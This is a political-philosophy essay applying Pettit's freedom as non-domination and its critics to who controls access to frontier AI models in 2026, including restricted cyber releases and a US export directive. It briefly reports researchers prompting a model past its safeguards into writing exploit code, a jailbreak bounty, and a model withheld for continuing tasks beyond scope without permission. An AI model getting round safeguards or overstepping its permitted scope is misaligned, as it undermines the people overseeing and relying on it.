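# Who should hold and use powerful AI: non-domination, equality and the concentration of power

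## How access to the most capable AI systems is decided in 2026

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, analyse contracts and plan laboratory experiments. A few companies train them, including Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google. In the years after ChatGPT appeared, launching a model meant opening it to anyone, as the Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) recalled in October. In 2026 the companies began offering their strongest models first, and sometimes only, to users they had approved, and the US government has been involved in choosing those users.

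People disagree about whether anyone should have the power to decide who gets access to the most capable AI systems, and on what grounds. The dispute is as much about political philosophy as technology policy. They appeal to freedom from arbitrary power, equality, ownership, the prevention of harm, openness and the danger of concentrated power. They often misunderstand one another because "access" can mean several different things.

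### What access covers

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the model, alter it and remove its restrictions. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. The holder of a system has its weights and sets its rules, and users send the system requests on the holder's terms. A bank that pays for Claude is a user, so it cannot retrain the model or keep it running if Anthropic switches it off.

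The companies that hold the most capable AI systems also use them, with access that most outsiders lack. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June, it reported that its own protein designers had already used the model to speed up parts of drug design by around ten times. Google planned to give a version of Gemini 4 Argon without cybersecurity restrictions to outside defenders and its internal teams, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026).

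Most outside users get a model with safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with specified dangerous tasks. Many of the filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block those that look harmful. A developer can lift some safeguards for certain customers only. Restricted access means releasing a model, or a version of it without safeguards, only to users whom the model's holder or a government has approved.

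Two people with the same permission to use an AI system can get very different amounts of work out of it, because price and computing capacity limit how much they can use it. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, cost two and a half times as much once free credits ran out. In June Anthropic opened the public version of its new model to subscribers on monthly plans for two weeks, after which they were to pay for use separately until the company had enough capacity.

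Timing matters too, above all in computer security, where a defender who gets a model two months before an attacker can spend those months repairing flaws. A developer that keeps a model's weights can also change the terms of access, though customers can complain or leave. With its June models, Anthropic began requiring that business customers' traffic be kept for 30 days. Security professionals can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, but the company may narrow or withdraw that access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

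### One model, different capabilities

Anthropic released two products on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It put Fable 5 on general sale but limited Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is notified. The same happens with suspected distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch, and the two products performed effectively alike in those sessions.

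Some users meet these switches far more often than the average. An accountant may never meet one, while a security researcher can meet them all day. In Anthropic's tests, with the classifiers set to block outright, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks. The company described the same model with those safeguards lifted as having the strongest cyber capabilities in the world. The public version fell back to Opus 4.8 on most of biologists' requests in their field, and Anthropic planned a separate programme that would remove the biology safeguards for selected researchers while leaving the cyber safeguards on. The same weights thus underlie at least three products for outsiders. Anthropic conceded that its classifiers also catch harmless requests, so some people who pose no danger lose a capability.

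According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that have both harmless and harmful uses when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk. As a result, two subscribers who pay the same price can ask Astra the same question and receive different help.

### The restricted releases of 2026

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the system |
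|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic starts Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| Between April and June | The White House objects to a plan to add about 70 more | Still about 50 |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing | About 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public for Fable 5, Glasswing partners for Mythos 5 |
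| 12 June to 1 July | A US export-control directive takes effect | At first no customer for either model, from 26 June some US organisations for Mythos 5 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in stages | Selected organisations, then paying customers |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cyber defenders |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of cyber access | Security professionals who apply and pass checks |

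Anthropic explained its first restricted release, of a model called Mythos Preview, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had found thousands of severe flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic limited access to eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and did not plan to release the model generally. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement, though how they did so remained unclear.

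Anthropic next proposed to expand access to about 120 organisations in total, and the White House objected. The Next Web, relaying an anonymous official's remarks to Bloomberg, reported concerns that the new users might misuse the model and that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was already a user. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, attributes the concern about capacity to the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials. These are second-hand accounts, and Anthropic declined to comment. If they are right, vetting can address the concern about misuse but not the one about capacity, which would apply to even the most trustworthy hospital or water company because any new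 user adds to the demand for computing power.

The expansion went ahead anyway on 2 June, at twice the size. Anthropic admitted about 150 further organisations after what it described as several weeks of work with the US government and others, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic judged that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security hours later, CyberScoop reported. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools, far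 more than it had admitted.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough to release such capabilities to everyone. One week later it put Fable 5 on general sale and said its new safeguards were robust enough. Outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the safeguards, and an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour) in over 1,000 hours, but Anthropic made the decision to release the model to the public.

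This arrangement lasted three days, until 12 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government directive, issued under export-control powers, to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. This included its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order met none of those conditions.

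The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it still added a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

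Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. In his confirmation, reported by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had served to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic held the weights throughout, but its customers, whom it put at hundreds of millions, had only been able to use the model and lost that access in one evening.

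The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, as Axios noted in *Trump puts allies on notice*. Government concerns had also forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that he wanted trusted partners included in the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

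OpenAI voluntarily delayed its next model, Astra, after finding in August that it might reach the "Critical" level of the company's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties precautions to measured risks. During the delay, OpenAI gave vetted cyber defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its existing model (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

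OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, starting with organisations in its Daybreak programme. Subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that approved Daybreak customers could use Astra for common defensive tasks, but only certain partners received its most advanced cyber capabilities.

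Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google's Fairwind Program vets organisations, admits only approved teams within them and forbids partners to resell or share their access. Google says on its *Fairwind Program* page that the due-diligence checks are meant to limit the tools to defensive and research purposes. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, which starts at €100 a month according to Xataka, were to get access next, with no date set for a public release. Google later expanded the Gemini 4 family, and the developer Simon Willison published test results and costs for three other models in it, Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen.

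By October, access was shifting from invitation to application. Anthropic had already announced another $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers secure open-source software, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October it divided its verification programme into three tiers. The lowest covers work such as malware analysis. Individual researchers with a government photo ID and a paid plan can apply for it and can expect a decision in about two days. The middle tier covers authorised attacks that test a client's or an employer's defences. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. The highest tier covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and allows 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government. Rejected applicants may apply again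 after seven days. By early December the programme also included a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

Xataka had complained that the companies choose users by criteria nobody outside can audit. Anthropic's published requirements partly address this, since applicants can now see what evidence to provide. But outsiders still cannot check how the company weighs that evidence, and Anthropic warns that fitting a published profile does not guarantee approval. Xataka also suspected a commercial motive alongside safety. Limits on access help keep out rivals that try to extract a model's hidden reasoning. The same week, OpenAI had broken up one such campaign, which it partly attributed to people linked to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

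A company can also decide not to release a model. According to Xataka, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, ready for its developer conference but withdrew it the day before because, in tests, the model continued with tasks outside its scope without the user's permission. In November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic disputed whether to release new models that the public had not seen or keep them for internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, which relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Some people wanted development to stop. The sources are mostly anonymous, and they describe a debate rather than a settled policy. A company that keeps a model internal can still use it, and is then both its holder and its only user.

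Since April, people have gained or lost access to these capabilities depending on what they might do with them, their citizenship, what they can pay, how many chips a company had to spare, and whether an official or an executive was satisfied. Some of these reasons may be good. What principle justifies giving access to some people and not others, and who has the right to decide?

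## Freedom as non-domination, and its critics

Republican political theory, which has no connection with the American party, starts from the right to decide. Its idea of freedom comes from ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave, meaning anyone who had a master, even one who never gave an order. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, built a modern theory on this idea in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. In *Sommario per punti*, his summary for the book's Italian edition, Pettit (2000) called this ideal freedom as non-domination and presented it alongside two more familiar ones, freedom as the absence of interference and freedom as self-mastery.

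### What counts as domination

On the 1997 definition, one agent dominates another if it can deliberately and arbitrarily interfere in at least some of the other's choices. Markoc states the definition this way, then rejects it, in the thesis *A Critique of the Republican Conception of Freedom* (2011).

An agent can dominate others just by having the capacity to interfere with them, even if the agent never uses it, but the agent has to know about that capacity. In *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a New York University colloquium, Pettit (2026) argues that someone who does not know they have the means to interfere cannot decide to use them, and so does not yet have the power to interfere.

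To interfere is to worsen someone's options on purpose. An agent can remove an option, attach a penalty to it or mislead the person about it. An offer that the person can refuse is not interference, because it adds an option and leaves the others as they were. An illness or a flood is not interference either, because nobody intends it, though poor health and poverty often put people in someone else's power.

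In 1997 Pettit called power "arbitrary" when nothing forced the agent who held it to track the interests of the person affected. Many readers took the word to mean "unjustified", which would make it impossible to say who is free without first settling what is just. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) records that Pettit later replaced it with "uncontrolled". On the newer version, if another agent has the power to interfere in my choice, I am free only if I control that power, meaning that the agent can use it only on terms I impose.

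The definition's last clause limits domination to particular choices. An employer may be able to punish an employee for her political opinions but have no power over where she lives. Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, lists several factors, including how long the power lasts, what kind of interference it allows and how difficult or dangerous it is to use. A mugger in an empty park dominates his victim for a few minutes, while a husband under an old marriage law dominated his wife for as long as they were married.

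### The kindly master and the locked cabinet

The main argument for the theory concerns a slave whose master lets him do as he pleases. If freedom is the absence of interference, this slave is free in everything he does, and most people find that hard to accept.

Pettit bases his diagnosis on an argument from Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of freedom as non-interference. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors and insisted that every door be open, including those the person does not want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit agrees, but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at will. Even when they are all open, whoever walks through one does so with the doorkeeper's permission. The slave is in the same position, because he can do what he wants only as long as his master wants him to be able to. Keeping the master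 in a good mood no more frees him than learning to enjoy prison frees the prisoner. Pettit says the same of a worker whose employer can dismiss her at will, even if the employer is indulgent and wishes he did not have that power.

One person can also interfere with another without dominating them. In an example that Simpson takes from Pettit, I want to drink less, so I give you the key to my alcohol cabinet and make you promise to return it only 24 hours after I ask. When I ask and you make me wait, you interfere with my choice, but you do not dominate me, because you are acting on my terms. If you kept the key because I annoyed you, or because you had your own views about my health, you would dominate me, even if the delay were the same.

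Pettit treats law in a similar way. A law against assault interferes with everyone by restricting them under threat of punishment. It need not dominate them if they share control over it through both elections and contestation, meaning that they can challenge the authorities in the courts, in the media or on the streets. The comparison is imperfect because the drinker asked for the restriction, while many citizens voted against the law that binds them. Pettit therefore needs to explain how people can control a law they did not want.

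### Private power, state power and two tests

Republicans distinguish private domination by other people and organisations (*dominium*) from public domination by the state (*imperium*). They rely mainly on the state to remedy private domination, but any state strong enough to do that is also strong enough to dominate its citizens.

Nobody can be secure against every possible interference, so Pettit needs a standard for how much protection is enough. On his "eyeball test", people have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other's power to interfere. A timid person with good legal protection passes the test even if she lowers her eyes, but a brave slave who stares his master down fails it because he still has good reason to be afraid.

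The protection covers what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving and changing jobs. A liberty is basic only if everyone can exercise it at the same time without spoiling it for others, so driving on whichever side of the road one likes could never qualify. The list varies with a society's culture and technology, and includes whatever choices people need to function there.

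The test permits large differences in wealth. One citizen may own a private plane while another does not, provided the second does not have to defer to the first. But someone who is homeless or needs urgent medical care may have to accept help on any terms, so Pettit wants the state to guarantee social security, education and legal counsel. He also wants laws that let people defend themselves, for example by divorcing or forming a union. The law need not provide all the protection, since the prospect of disgrace can also keep the rich from using some of their powers. Like relational egalitarians, Pettit thinks equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another.

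Pettit describes three powers that would make the state a dominator: to keep people inside its borders, to single out individuals for special treatment, and to choose whatever general laws it likes. He would limit these, respectively, with a right to leave, with the rule of law and independent courts, and with elections and contestation. His standard is the "tough-luck test". If the government builds a prison near your house and you have an equal share in an effective system of control, you have reason to think that the decision was bad luck and would have gone against you even if no official had wished you ill. This is his answer about unwanted laws, but it requires less control than the cabinet example suggested, because the drinker decides when the key comes back, whereas the citizen has only an equal share in a system that often decides against her.

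### Is the probability of interference all that matters?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a stricter version of freedom as non-interference, on which people lose freedom only when others prevent them from acting, or probably would. They accept that a master's power is bad for the slave, but argue that non-interference already accounts for the harm. A powerful person is usually more likely to interfere than a weak one. The slave also loses combinations of actions, because he may be able to speak freely or refuse to flatter his master, but he cannot do both without being stopped. Carter and Kramer think that once we count these lost combinations and weight them by probability, we don't need the concept of domination to explain the harm.

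A little arithmetic shows where the two sides part. If people interfere only when they want to, then

P(interference) = P(wanting to interfere) × P(succeeding, given that one wants to).

Suppose a kind master feels like interfering on one day in a thousand and always succeeds, while a hostile neighbour tries every day but the law stops him 999 times in a thousand. The chance of interference on a given day is the same. Carter and Kramer think the two threaten freedom equally, if the interference would be equally bad. Republicans think the master is the greater threat, because his victim depends on his mood.

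Lovett and Pettit explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that republicans do care about probability. They want interference to be as unlikely as possible when a powerful agent wants to interfere, however rarely that happens. Pettit adds that being under someone's power is itself a ground for complaint, whatever the chance that they will use it.

The remaining disagreement is about a master so reliably kind that his slave never has to flatter him or watch his mood. Carter and Kramer can say this slave has lost almost no freedom, though he may have other complaints. Pettit says he is as much a slave as ever. I doubt further argument about definitions will settle this.

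Republicans' dispute with Carter and Kramer matters less for the design of institutions than one might expect. Lawmakers seldom know who will hold a power in ten years or what they will want, so both sides have reason to limit it. They will disagree when a safeguard is expensive and abuse is very unlikely. Carter and Kramer might then leave the power alone, while a republican would still have a reason to restrain it.

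### Gaus and the forgotten missiles

Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, objected that Pettit's definition counts people as less free even when abuse of power is very unlikely. He imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s because he enjoyed maintaining them. The general had no wish to fire them, and the people within range had never heard of him. Gaus argued that, on Pettit's definition, the general made all of these people less free, because he could have interfered with them and only his own inclinations held him back. Their freedom would then have increased on the day he gave the missiles up. Gaus accepted that they had been less secure than they thought, but found it absurd to say that they had been less free.

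Lovett and fellow philosopher Christopher McCammon respond that domination can exist only within a social relationship, in which people take account of one another when deciding what to do. Nobody took account of the general, so on this view he dominated nobody. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects this defence, although he is on the republican side. He argues that victims of manipulation are often unaware of the manipulator, and it would be odd if their ignorance protected their freedom.

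Bryan accepts instead that the general does make people less free. He denies that this is absurd, because a man could keep nuclear weapons as a hobby only if states had failed to track them and enforce the law. He thinks the demand for protection against unlikely interference works best as a check on institutions, since each remote threat reveals a gap they could close. He counts only threats that come from intentional action, bear on a person's standing as a citizen and are possible without drastic changes in human nature or society. This excludes earthquakes, as well as a general who might one day develop supernatural powers.

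The philosopher Paul Sagar has extended Gaus's objection to the economy. The oil producers' cartel OPEC could raise its prices sharply and hurt people worldwide, and nothing obliges it to consider their interests. Sagar thinks that a republican must either call nearly everyone unfree or demand a radical change in the market economy. Bryan accepts Sagar's diagnosis and the demand for radical change, and wants international rules to constrain such powers. He also admits that the more protections a republic puts beyond the reach of ordinary politics, the fewer decisions its citizens can make for themselves, even though their control of the state is what keeps it from dominating them.

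Bryan's defence keeps the theory usable, but only when combined with an assessment of likely harm. With the theory, a government can identify the general, OPEC and an abusive employer as unchecked powers, but it cannot deal with all of them at once. To decide which to deal with first, it has to ask how likely each is to do harm and how bad the harm would be, the questions Carter and Kramer started with.

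### Simpson's coalitions

If Thomas Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, is right, nobody can ever be free in Pettit's sense, and the theory would be useless as a goal for institutions. His argument, slightly simplified, runs like this:

1. A state that can protect citizens from one another can also dominate them, unless the people are able to check it.
2. No citizen can check it alone. The people have this power only together, and they have it before they organise, just as bathers on a beach can save a drowning swimmer before they have linked arms.
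3. If unorganised people can have a power together in this way, then so can other groups. For any individual there are enough people nearby to overpower her.
4. Only their own restraint stops them, and on Pettit's view a master's restraint does not make his slave free.
5. Either the people cannot check the state, in which case the state dominates everyone, or they can, in which case they dominate each individual themselves.

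Simpson supports the third and fourth steps with the example of a slave who has three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two of them could. All three are kind, but the slave still has good reason to ingratiate himself with them, which Pettit regards as a mark of unfreedom. Simpson then gives a similar example from an Indian village, where a Dalit, a member of the castes once treated as untouchable, draws water from a shared well. In the past the upper castes might have killed him for it. Now the villagers sincerely reject the caste system and he draws water without giving it a thought, though only their beliefs have changed.

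Lovett and Pettit accept most of the steps but dispute the third. They argue that wanting to act together does not give people the power to do so unless they also know that the others want it and have some plan that all of them can see. Two people living near a park may both wish to attack a woman who jogs there every evening. If neither knows about the other, and sounding out a neighbour would be risky, they do not yet have the power to attack her together, though they might acquire it later.

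Some groups do meet these conditions. Lovett and Pettit describe a café in the American South in the early twentieth century where the white customers all know that if one of them orders a Black customer to leave, the others will back him up. Together they dominate that customer even if no one gives the order. A government can break up this kind of power by making such cooperation difficult and dangerous.

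Citizens in a healthy democracy can meet the conditions for resisting their government, because they know that others will support a protest against abuse. This does not mean they have a shared plan for persecuting one person. Pettit compares them to drivers, who together prevent collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no way to coordinate an attack on cyclists.

This reply defeats the claim that republican freedom is impossible, but it means the theory has to rely on probability after all where groups have yet to form. The slave with three kind masters may still have every reason to fear them, since they could easily reach an agreement. Lovett and Pettit say that he fears the likelihood of coming under their power, which is different from being under it already, but he might reasonably feel that this distinction makes little difference to him.

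Simpson concludes, as older republicans did, that freedom depends on the virtue of one's fellow citizens. Pettit is closer to this view than their dispute suggests. He ends his 2024 essay by saying that law cannot prevent domination unless people are brave enough to assert their rights and willing to cooperate in controlling the state. Lovett and Pettit likewise doubt that intimidated or apathetic citizens could resist a government that abused its power. In practice, a right to challenge the powerful does little good if those who hold it are afraid to use it or expect nobody to join them.

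### Kolodny's complaint about rank

Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), agrees with republicans that slavery and caste are wrong but thinks republicans have misunderstood why. In his view, the slave's basic complaint is that he ranks beneath another person. Pettit, who quotes the book at length to answer it, calls this rival ideal non-subordination.

On the non-domination view, what an agent could do to you is objectionable even if the agent never does it, and this applies to any agent, including an organisation. Kolodny argues that this makes domination inescapable, because other people could always form a group and turn on you. Simpson makes a similar argument. A complaint about rank avoids this problem because it concerns actual relationships between individual people.

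On this account, a person can be subordinate because someone has power over her, because she has less power than others over third parties, or because people give her less regard for no good reason. The inequality must also show in the relationship. The superior uses the power or welcomes having it, or the inferior submits to it, perhaps by feeling grateful that the superior has not used it. The inequality is less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to leave. The state is not a person, so it cannot rank above anyone, but its officials can. Kolodny thinks they avoid this if they act for impersonal reasons, answer to the citizens and give them equal opportunity to influence decisions.

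Pettit replies to the charge that domination is inescapable by arguing that you are dominated only when it is possible *for* an agent to interfere with you, because you are then already under its power. The possibility *that* such an agent will appear one day may give you cause to worry, but it is not domination. This answers Kolodny if the reply to Simpson holds.

Pettit then considers Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Suppose the law gives Torvald power over his wife, but he has only good intentions toward her and regrets having that power. Pettit says that a defender of non-subordination must regard Nora's problem as solved, even though the law has not changed. Worse, on that view Nora could have solved it herself by refusing to submit, and would be partly to blame if she did not.

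I think this goes too far. According to Pettit's own summary of the book, submission alone is enough for subordination, so Nora is still beneath Torvald if she is grateful for his restraint, however scrupulous he is. Her defiance would not free her from subordination either if he went on using his power. But the argument succeeds in a narrower case. If Torvald renounces his power in practice and Nora is indifferent to it, their relationship may be free of subordination on Kolodny's view, whereas a republican would still want to change the law that allows him to change his mind.

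Non-domination remains usable despite Kolodny's objection, but his own ideal covers wrongs that non-domination misses, such as treating someone as inferior without having any power to interfere with her. Pettit concedes that both ideals may have attractions, and they support many of the same reforms, including legal protection for spouses and employees. They differ most over organisations and voluntary restraint. On Pettit's view a corporation can dominate people, but on Kolodny's only the individuals who run it could stand above them. If those individuals promise to use their power well and keep the promise, Kolodny may have no complaint left, but Pettit would still ask who could stop them if they broke it.

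## Whether control over access to AI is domination

Whoever decides who may use a frontier AI system has power over other people. Whether that power is domination depends on what its holder can do to the weaker party, which choices the power affects and who controls the holder. These factors differ for a company's customers, a company under government orders, a country without a frontier system and an organisation that never got access. Many of these parties are organisations, and Pettit assumes that if dominating an organisation matters, it matters because of the effect on the people in it.

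### Companies and their users

A company that keeps a model's weights can interfere with its users in every way on Pettit's list. It can remove an option by closing an account. It can replace one option with another, as Anthropic does when it sends a biologist's question from Fable 5 to a weaker model. It could misrepresent an option by hiding that switch, though Anthropic notifies the user. It can also threaten to do any of these.

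Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that companies use their models to govern users. People can usually break a law and risk the penalty, but a model that refuses a request makes the forbidden act impossible, and the user may have no recourse even when the terms of service are ambiguous. Lazar judges how serious a power is by how strongly it affects a person, how much of her life it covers and how many people are subject to it. A company exercises little power over one user when its chatbot refuses to draw a celebrity, but a great deal in total when it sets the rules for hundreds of millions of users.

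Some refusals affect important choices. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access to end the bid. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, accepts that the ban may seem reasonable but objects that a private company decided who could be a candidate. The example is weaker than he suggests because, although running for office is a basic liberty in a democracy, it is much less clear that entering a chatbot as a candidate is one.

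The user's main protection is that she can leave. Hamilton, writing mostly about advertising and social media, gives two reasons why this is not enough. Leaving is too hard when a person's email, documents and work all run through the same few companies, and those who leave still live under politicians and laws that the platforms have influenced. The first reason also applies to AI models, but more to some users than others. A copywriter with three comparable models to choose from can easily switch. A security researcher who needs a model without cyber safeguards will find few companies that offer one, and those companies vet their customers. The same company may therefore dominate the researcher in her work but have almost no power over the copywriter.

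### Governments and foreign countries

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, which removed an option from the company. Republican theorists ask whether the people subject to such a power share control over it. Anthropic could protest and negotiate, and its American customers could vote. But the order gave no specific details of the security concern, so they could not effectively contest it. Customers also had little basis for believing that they had merely been unlucky, as Pettit's tough-luck test requires.

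Foreign customers had even less control. They could not vote in American elections, and the order singled them out by nationality.

Hamilton thinks power across borders is the hardest kind to check. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, so an American company had to decide whether to block a government's content. Before an important Turkish election, Elon Musk's company X censored some posts at the government's demand. The people affected had no authority over the executives who made these decisions. Both cases concerned what people could see and say, but power over access to AI has a similar structure. A foreign bank or ministry that relies on an American model depends on executives and officials whom its country's citizens cannot remove.

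A country can bargain, buy from another supplier or build its own system. Hamilton counts the European Union's digital laws and the forced sale of TikTok in the United States as partial checks on foreign companies. Both depended on large markets that companies did not want to lose, and a small country has much less to bargain with. He therefore wants supranational institutions where people can hold companies to account. Such institutions would have helped little in June unless they could also review the American government's orders.

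### When refusing access is interference

If Anthropic denies a firm access, the firm keeps everything it had before. Its rivals may now find flaws faster than it can, but Pettit would regard this as a difference in comparative power, which is not domination. Kolodny counts such a difference as a possible source of subordination.

Every shop can also refuse to sell. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues that markets, which Pettit's main books barely discuss, are a major problem for him because he holds that the mere possibility of arbitrary interference takes away freedom. If refusing a customer were interference, every seller would dominate everyone who wanted to buy. A republican can reply that in a competitive market no single seller controls whether a buyer gets the product. This reply fails when only two or three companies have a product and all of them choose their customers.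 Even then, the excluded firm still has to show that refusal is interference.

To interfere with someone is to make their options worse than some baseline. If Anthropic refuses a firm access to its AI, the firm's options are no worse than they were the day before, but they are worse than if Anthropic had agreed. On the second baseline, every refusal is interference, including a neighbour's refusal to lend his car. Maas's *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025) comes close to this broader view, since it counts as interference cases where an agent could give someone the means to reach a goal and chooses not to. Without some limit, this would mean that anyone with money to spare interferes with everyone who needs it.

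An obvious limit is what people are entitled to. Kolodny thinks interference is either invading someone's body or property or leaving them with worse choices than they are entitled to, and Pettit says his own view is not very different. But then we must know whether an organisation is entitled to access before we can say whether refusing it access is domination, and the concept of domination was supposed to help us decide who is entitled to access. A more useful baseline would start from facts about people's lives, such as what they already depend on, what they need to take part in society and what dangers they face.

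### A hospital outside Project Glasswing

An executive at Baptist Health South Florida said that healthcare appeared to be absent from the partner list for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. He noted that hospitals run old software, rely heavily on outside vendors and have thin or negative margins. Anthropic's June expansion of the project included some healthcare operators but left most hospitals out.

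**Dependence already formed.** Suppose a hospital has rebuilt its security checks around a model and dismissed the contractor who used to do them. If the company then withdraws the model, the hospital is worse off than it was before the withdrawal, and perhaps worse off than if it had never signed up. This is interference on any ordinary account. But the excluded hospital has never used Mythos, so it has no such complaint. A neighbouring hospital that used the model for a few months might have one, even if it needed the model less. If existing dependence were the only baseline for judging interference, a company could avoid complaints by giving fewer hospitals access.

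The excluded hospital may still depend on Mythos indirectly. UNC Health, in North Carolina, was working with vendors that were preparing updates based on their work with the new models. If Anthropic cut off one of those vendors, hospitals that had never been its customers could lose repairs they were counting on.

Maas argues that people increasingly depend on AI systems to exercise the basic liberties they need to live as equals. Hospitals, courts and benefit offices use such systems to make decisions, and nobody can opt out of all of them. Maas counts it as interference when a system denies someone a benefit it could have granted, whether or not the denial is justified. On her account, the interference is non-arbitrary only if the people affected know how decisions are made, have a say in them and have regulation that makes their say count. Maas finds all three lacking. In *Making Sense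 of Digital Domination* (2025), she concludes that everyone in a modern digital society is dominated.

This conclusion does not apply directly to the hospital, because Maas is concerned with systems that make decisions about people, whereas the hospital wants to use one. She is also unsure who is dominated, by whom and from when. In the Netherlands, a system for childcare benefits was more likely to flag people of non-Dutch nationality as fraud risks. Maas asks whether she, as a Dutch citizen without children, was dominated by it too. She answers that everyone is vulnerable because companies can release new technology before the public has any control over it. Her objection that companies release systems too freely is almost the opposite of the hospital's complaint, but both are about decisions that the company makes.

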